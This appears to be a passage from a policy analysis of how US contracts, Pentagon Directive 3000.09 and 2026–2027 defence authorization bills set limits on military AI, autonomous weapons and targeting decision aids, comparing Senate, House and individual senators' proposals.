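xAI reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work. With several suppliers available, a limit in one contract removes one product and leaves the use itself open. Anthropic's refusal had an effect mainly because Claude was already so widely installed.

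### Who should set the limits?

The department thinks an elected government, acting within the law, should decide how the military uses what it buys. Voters can't remove a supplier's chief executive, who answers to a board. Following four suppliers' separate lists of prohibitions would also be a nuisance for a headquarters that runs several models, and a model that stopped helping in the middle of an attack could get people killed.

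This argument is partly right, but much of the law it relies on doesn't exist yet. Where Congress has passed no law, "any lawful use" means whatever the department's own policies allow, and the Secretary can change those policies. An appointed official then sets the limits, and that official is accountable to voters only through the President.

The argument is also a better reason to refuse Anthropic's terms than to punish the company for offering them. Senator Chris Coons made this complaint in June, when he introduced a bill on military AI and criticised threats against companies that "balk at demands to perform illegal acts" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026). If he had Anthropic in mind, he overstated the case, because US law does not forbid autonomous weapons. The department can reply that buying elsewhere would not have been enough, since its contractors might build Claude into equipment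 it depends on.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Anthropic's objection could therefore lapse as models become more reliable.

Officials could reasonably argue that testers should judge reliability. It depends on the whole weapon and where troops use it, and a supplier that issues a blanket refusal considers neither. But a supplier knows how its model fails better than most customers do, and the Pentagon's test office has lost about half its staff.

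Civil liberties are a stronger reason than unreliability for refusing mass surveillance. A system that tracked millions of Americans accurately would be more worrying than one that often lost track of them, and the civil liberties objection would still apply however much the model improved.

Anthropic's two exceptions also do not cover decision aids. Claude's reported targeting work in the Iran campaign did not count as a fully autonomous weapon because people approved the strikes. A contractual limit on fully autonomous weapons therefore has the same gap as Directive 3000.09, and the company may have little means of checking whether the military follows even that limit on a classified network.

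The department might address Katsas's worry about tampering by buying a fixed version of a model, testing it and running it where the supplier cannot alter it. It would then have to give up automatic improvements, which fits poorly with its aim of adopting new models within 30 days of release.

### What Congress already requires

Lawful-use clauses make legislation more important, because when Congress forbids a use, every supplier's contract with such a clause stops allowing it. The duties Congress has imposed on autonomous weapons so far do not prohibit any use. The Congressional Research Service describes the first two duties in the table, and AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* summarises the third.

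| Provision | What the department must tell the defence committees |
|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024 act, section 251 | Any change to Directive 3000.09, with a description and the reasons, within 30 days |
| Fiscal year 2025 act, section 1066 | A comprehensive report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons |
| Fiscal year 2026 act, section 1061 | Waivers of the directive, with a description of the weapon, the reason and the expected duration |

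Under Section 251, the committees may learn of a change after it has happened. If the Secretary abolished senior review, a service could field the loitering munition without it within a week, and the committees might not hear of the change for another three weeks. They could object then, but the weapon could already be in use.

The waiver rule is slightly more useful than it appears. The directive sets no time limit on waivers, but the rule at least requires an official to state how long each one will last. The rule may also cover more than waivers of senior review, because it refers to waivers of the directive generally. If the Barrier Removal Board excused a weapon from the directive's testing rules, the department would arguably have to report that too.

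None of this covers a weapon that falls under one of the directive's exemptions, which needs no waiver, or a decision aid like Maven. Congress could go further by writing the directive's requirements into law or refusing to fund particular weapons or uses of AI, two options the Congressional Research Service lists.

### The Senate committee's framework

The Senate Armed Services Committee took up the first of those options in its defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The committee approved the bill 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). Liang reports that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The framework sets conditions for these weapons without trying to stop them.

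The bill repeats the directive's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". These phrases alone would decide few cases, so the committee listed what a system must have. The right-hand column below applies the list to the loitering munition.

| Requirement | What it could mean for the munition |
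|---|---|
| Operators can supervise it and receive adequate monitoring data | A display of where it is and which truck it is following |
| Operators can intervene or end the attack | An abort command |
| A fail-safe enables manual control | An operator can steer it away if the software misbehaves |
| It keeps records of target selection data and logic | The images, score and software version behind each dive |

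A munition that searches for targets on its own while the enemy jams its communications link would have trouble meeting the first three requirements. A strict reading of the bill would rule it out, but on a looser reading, a weapon "allows for" supervision if an operator can supervise it whenever the link works. The committee's enthusiasm for these weapons suggests the looser reading, though a clause on lost communications would have been much clearer.

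The requirement for records is hard for munitions to meet, because a munition destroys its memory when it explodes. It would have to transmit the data before impact, and jamming could prevent that. Recording the "logic" is also difficult. A neural network doesn't keep a list of reasons for its decisions, so investigators would probably have to rerun the same software version on the same images.

The committee also wants a repository of incidents, covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be the most useful item in the bill, since a near miss in one unit can be the fourth of its kind across the force. But people mostly notice near misses when they are watching, so the repository would include a supervised gun that aims at a friendly aircraft but might omit an unsupervised munition that nearly hits a logging truck.

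Rocco adds in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the Pentagon would have to review and verify AI models and assess their effects on privacy. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that weapons work against adaptive adversaries in realistic conditions. But Liang notes that the department's budget request for the same year proposed shrinking that office further by cutting its budget by two-thirds.

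The bill's only outright ban is on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It omits the ban on AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on 2 June. AI could therefore still rank nuclear targets for the President, who would have little chance to check the ranking if there were only minutes to decide.

### The House provision and the rival bills

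The House Armed Services Committee took a different approach in section 1513 of its bill, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. A subcommittee's May draft of the section would give the Secretary a year to update Directive 3000.09 and related policies to cover AI used for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation". (Weaponeering means matching a weapon to a target.) Maven would plainly fall within that description.

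The House draft would require policies on matters including approval, operator intervention, records, testing, training and periodic review, but it would leave most of their content to the department. For instance, the rules on operator intervention must be "realistic and combat-effective", and a Secretary who wanted to field systems quickly could decide that very little intervention meets that test. The draft would also require procedures for rapidly fielding a system after material changes to its software, data or setting, even though such changes call for more testing.

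Its reporting duties are stronger. The department would have to tell the committees twice a year through 2032 which systems and uses it had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. Those reports would presumably include decision aids, for which the department now has no comparable duty to report to Congress. A separate section would set up a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities from development through to operation.

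Section 1512 of the same draft would write into law a target of putting AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of public release. It requires compliance with existing testing rules, but staff who have 30 days to evaluate a model will be tempted to choose tests they can finish in that time.

Several Democratic senators introduced bills of their own in the weeks around the committee's vote.

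| Sponsor | Main limits | Gap or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Conditions on weapons, which became the basis of the committee's framework | Less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democrats' proposals |
| Kelly | Certification by the test director before the military fields certain weapons | Does not ban supervised weapons that intercept incoming threats |
| Schiff | Human authority over attacks, records of target selection, whistleblower protection, bans on AI in nuclear and mass surveillance cases | Overlapping definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
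| Slotkin | Limits on autonomous weapons, with appropriate human judgment and supervision | The Secretary may waive the limits in "extraordinary circumstances" |
| Gillibrand | A ban on AI for nuclear targeting | The committee left it out |

Developments Today's *New Legislation Targets Autonomous Weapons* says that Schiff's bill would give a human commander the final say over any action by an autonomous weapon. Taken literally, that would rule out autonomous weapons. But the bill's official title, which refers to "design and safety requirements" for these weapons, and its process for approving them suggest a milder restriction.

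Schiff's bill comes closest to covering the two uses Anthropic refused. If its surveillance ban became law, no supplier would need to negotiate one. A weakness of Slotkin's bill is its waiver for extraordinary circumstances, since almost any war could qualify. A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft also objected that her bill doesn't clearly define "appropriate", the same complaint critics have made about the directive since 2012.

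*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) concludes that the senators' proposals still leave important gaps in protecting civilians. The committee's records and incident reports would help people learn from a bad strike but would do less to prevent the first one, particularly if it began with a decision aid using old intelligence.

### The negotiated text of 8 December

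The Senate did not debate its committee's bill in July because a vote to take it up failed, with 50 in favor and 46 against when 60 votes were needed, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The text that the Senate Armed Services Committee released on 8 December therefore combines a bill that the full House had passed with one that had cleared only a Senate committee. Both chambers still had to pass the combined text, and the President had to sign it.

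Negotiators can drop or reword anything in either version, so the June framework and the House's section 1513 are evidence of what each committee wanted and shouldn't be cited as law. Section numbers can also change, so they don't show which provisions survived. For example, the provision on the department's new science board moved from section 221 of the Senate bill to section 213 of the negotiated text.

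The final act's effect will depend largely on whether it covers software that recommends targets, whether it sets requirements itself or directs the Secretary to write them, and who may waive them. A law that repeated the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and left the rest to the department would change very little.

Congress wants more autonomous weapons as well as more control over them. Section 212 of the text's House version deals with the availability of the test director's annual reports, possibly in response to the Pentagon's decision in August to stop publishing them. Section 226 concerns autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels, and section 113 concerns standards for autonomous weapons that protect against small drones.

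### Statute or directive?

A statute should last longer than a directive because repealing it takes another law, while the Secretary or the Deputy can replace a directive with a signature. But reporting duties often have end dates, like the 2029 limit on the yearly weapons reports, and Congress repeals old ones. The contents list of the Senate committee's bill, Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), includes a section repealing existing reporting requirements.

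Congress has lately moved faster than the department on autonomous weapons. It has added a new duty on them in each of the last three defence acts, while the department has reissued this directive only once in fourteen years and is months late with the next version. This record weakens the usual argument for a directive, that it is more flexible than a statute. Congress normally passes one defence act a year, so a badly drafted definition in a statute could cause trouble for at least that long.

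Enforcement is harder to compare. A superior can discipline an officer who breaks a directive, but nobody outside the department can do much if its leaders ignore their own rules. A law gives congressional committees something to hold hearings about, but it does not guarantee compliance. For example, the AI bodies required by the fiscal year 2026 act are overdue.

Officials pay more attention to Congress's demands when funding depends on them, even if the penalty is minor. The Senate bill would limit the Air Force Secretary's travel funds until a briefing on one laboratory project takes place. The committees could do the same for a late waiver notice or a missing annual report.

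Courts are unlikely to set limits where contracts and Congress have not. Anthropic could sue because the government had damaged its business, but even then the judges only had to decide whether the designations were lawful, not whether a language model should choose targets.

Congress should set by law who must approve a weapon, which decision aids need review and what records the military keeps, since none of these should change with each new model. The directive can then set test thresholds and definitions that may need revision as the military gains experience. Congress should also ask for notice before a change or waiver takes effect, except in emergencies, so that the committees can object before the weapon is deployed.
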